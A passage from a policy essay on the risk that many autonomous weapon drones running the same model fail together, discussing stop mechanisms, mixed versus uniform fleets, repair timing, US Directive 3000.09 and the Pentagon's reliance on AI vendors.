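All of these limits also reduce what the fleet can do when it works. A commander facing a thousand attacking vehicles will want more than 250 missiles. Caps therefore suit patrols, long sieges and the first months of a new design better than the defence of a collapsing front. An army might raise them as it gains experience with a model.

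### Stop commands and lost links

How quickly people can stop a weapon depends on how they supervise it. Scharre divides weapons that don't wait for approval into supervised ones, which carry on unless someone intervenes, and fully autonomous ones, which nobody can correct in time. With a supervised weapon, the delay includes the time it takes for a signal to arrive and for a person to realise that something is wrong. Realising that something is wrong often takes much longer, so a faster radio saves little time if headquarters needs six hours to identify a wreck.

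The stop mechanism should not depend on the software it is meant to stop. If a drone's main computer does not respond to its operators, as happened with the Navy's idling drone boats, it probably will not respond to a stop command either. A small separate receiver that cuts power to the weapon release could still work. The receivers would share faults across the fleet, but they would be simple enough to test thoroughly.

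A jammed drone cannot receive a stop command. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that lost communications are both the strongest reason for giving a weapon autonomy and the situation in which no human can stop it. One answer is to have each drone stop firing unless it receives a new signed message every thirty minutes. This would limit the thousand drones to about 1,000 wrong shots even if headquarters lost contact with all of them, but the enemy could disarm every drone in range by jamming for half an hour.

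A less drastic rule would let a drone that has lost its data link finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen and then stop. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could already keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link. Under this rule, the number of unsupervised shots can't exceed the number of targets that people approved before the link failed, provided the drone doesn't confuse one target with another on the way.

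Copies of the same model can also have different settings. An air-defence commander who expects jamming could set half the drones to land when they lose contact and the other half to keep shooting at missiles. Jamming would then halve the defence instead of ending it, and only half the fleet could do harm unsupervised. This is about the cheapest way for an army to vary its machines, but it does nothing about a flaw in the model itself.

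Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. If one operator handled every request from the thousand drones, the rule would allow at most 720 shots an hour, compared with the 2,000 the drones could otherwise fire. With ten operators the limit would be 7,200, so the rule would no longer slow the fleet, and its value would depend on how the operators used the five seconds.

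### The best argument for identical copies

When a soldier shoots at a friendly truck, the army can retrain that soldier and warn the others, but some will forget the warning and others will misunderstand it. If one of 1,000 identical drones makes the same mistake, engineers can add pictures of the truck to the training data, test the new model on thousands of similar scenes, and install it on every drone. All of them then stop making that mistake, or at least make it much less often.

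Fixing every copy of a machine can prevent many more mistakes than warning soldiers. Suppose 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 copied drones each make a certain mistake once in 10,000 hours. Over 1,000 hours of operations, the soldiers would make about 100 such mistakes, or about 50 if a warning after the first one halved the rate. The drones would make their first mistake after ten hours on average. If engineers then took 48 hours to install a complete fix, the drones would make about five more mistakes before it was in place and none afterward.

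Copies also have a great advantage in testing. A developer can run one model through a million simulated engagements before anyone arms it. A soldier who fought ten realistic exercises a day would need about 270 years to do as many, and the results would apply only to that soldier. Flying hours also add up across identical drones, because a fault in one reveals something about all the others. If a fleet of 1,000 drones is split equally among four designs, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flying hours takes forty hours to appear instead of ten, and engineers have four sets of faults to repair.

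A mixed fleet loses some of the main advantages of machines. An army that buys one design and spends the savings on testers, simulators and a fast repair team may well have fewer total failures than an army with a mixed fleet.

### When repair outruns harm

Whether that is enough depends on how the failures arrive. Let λ be the rate at which a fault makes each drone fail, and *D* the time from the first failure until the army has repaired or grounded the last drone. If drones meet the trigger separately, the expected number of failures is

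1 + *N*λ*D*.

If the army can tolerate *H* failures, it can fix the fault in time when *D* is less than (*H* − 1)/(*N*λ). In the last example, one drone in the fleet fails every ten hours, so an army that can tolerate 50 failures has about 20 days to find and fix the fault. A larger fleet reveals faults sooner but leaves less time to fix them. With 10,000 drones that each fail once in 1,000 hours, the same army has less than five hours.

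No repair is fast enough if the trigger reaches every drone in the same minute, and an enemy who has found a weakness will try to make that happen. If harm grows with the square of the number of drones that fail together, one loss of a thousand drones is as bad as nearly 28,000 separate losses of six. A record of many small faults, all quickly repaired, is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safe from a large one.

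A fix also has to reach the machines. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download anything, so technicians had to go to them and delete the file by hand, and recovery took days. A drone that has crashed in a field or lost its link cannot download a fix either. The fix may also have faults, and an army in a hurry to install it everywhere will be tempted to skip the staged release.

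Grounding is usually faster than repair, and a mixed fleet makes grounding easier, an advantage that the failure probabilities leave out. A commander with one design who hears of two strange strikes has to choose between flying drones that may be faulty and having none. With four designs, the commander can ground the suspect 250 and keep flying the other 750. Most commanders would presumably ground a suspect design much sooner if they had others to fly, which would shorten *D* for every fault, including those that engineers will take weeks to understand.

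### American policy

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the version that took effect on 25 January 2023 appears to be the latest public one. One of its stated purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive contains several of the measures described above. Weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or request operator input. After a software change, developers must retest the safety features. The 2023 revision added a page-long flowchart of decisions that officials must go through (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, 2023), but it still did not forbid autonomous weapons.

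CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, says that the directive required a rigorous review by senior officials unless the weapon qualified for an exemption. It also says that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive, although people often say that the directive requires one. Just Security reads the current policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it has none in the field.

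The directive is weak against shared failure because it deals with one weapon system at a time. It sets no limit on how many weapons may run the same model, so a design that passes review could go into a hundred thousand drones. Just Security raises the related problem that future weapons may be parts of a connected mesh, with much of the autonomy outside any single weapon. A fault in the mesh could then affect weapons that had each passed a separate review.

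On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon that June how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. An incident could also lead allies to restrict American bases or flights, he wrote, so a shared failure might harm the United States beyond the loss of drones and lives. A Senate committee has also approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

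Some of the memorandum's measures could make military AI systems more varied, while others could make them more alike. It criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to bring in models from several companies quickly. But it also tells them to make AI technologies available for multiple missions where possible, and to set up exchanges of data and models across the military and intelligence agencies. Sharing saves money and may improve each model, but it could also spread one set of wrong labels to many systems at once.

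Under another clause, companies must not be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House presents this as protection from suppliers who might cut off the armed forces in wartime. It would also stop a supplier from pushing an unchecked update to the whole fleet, as CrowdStrike did to its customers. How much safety the clause adds will depend on whether the government tests changes before approving them or only signs off on them.

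### Several suppliers, but perhaps one model per job

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed defence leaders how much they relied on one company. Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to MeriTalk. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes defence leaders realising that they might lose access to Anthropic and would struggle without it. In May Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and never would be again, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). By then the department had made deals with eight AI developers.

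Michael worried about losing a supplier, which requires a different remedy from many systems making the same mistake. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive who deals with the Pentagon, told reporters that officials want to replace Anthropic with four model providers. Waldron also expected different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, managing supplies and choosing targets. If the Pentagon gives each job to the one model that does it best, it will have four suppliers but only one model choosing targets. Waldron said officials did not want to go "all in" on one model because they might need to go all in on another six months later. Avoiding that commitment makes it easier to replace a model with a known fault, but at any given moment the fleet would be as uniform as before.

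A spare model is still worth having because, if the army has already tested it on the same drones, it can switch within hours of discovering a fault in the first model. That may be much faster than a repair. To make such changes easier, defence officials have asked cloud companies to make their services work together, but the software that connects those services would be another possible source of shared faults.

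Drones from different makers sometimes share autonomy software, though the public evidence is patchy. Just Security describes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that both work through Anduril's Lattice platform, but Anduril makes both. In a clearer case, the Pentagon paid Auterion, an American-German software company, in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that let manually flown drones follow a target on their own. Ukraine buys such drones from many small manufacturers, so a flaw in the kit could affect machines that have little else in common. Many makers also build on the same open-source flight-control programs, such as ArduPilot, which steer the aircraft but do not choose targets.

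For Replicator, a US programme that bought drones from several companies, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose three firms in November 2024 to develop software for coordinating large groups of them. Any of the three products could end up linking drones from different makers. The US Air Force took another approach with its first two designs for drone wingmen, which fly alongside crewed fighters. It assigned mission software from RTX to the General Atomics aircraft and from Shield AI to Anduril's. Both programs follow a common government standard, so that the Air Force can move software from one aircraft to the other. The Air Force therefore has two different programs for now, but could easily put whichever does better on both aircraft.

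A buyer needs to know which model each drone runs, what data the developer trained it on and which code libraries it uses, because the makers' names alone don't show whether two drones are likely to fail together. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that suppliers document their training data and known failure modes before they can win a contract. If the Pentagon collected those documents for every drone, it could at least check whether developers had trained two designs on the same pictures before treating the designs as independent.
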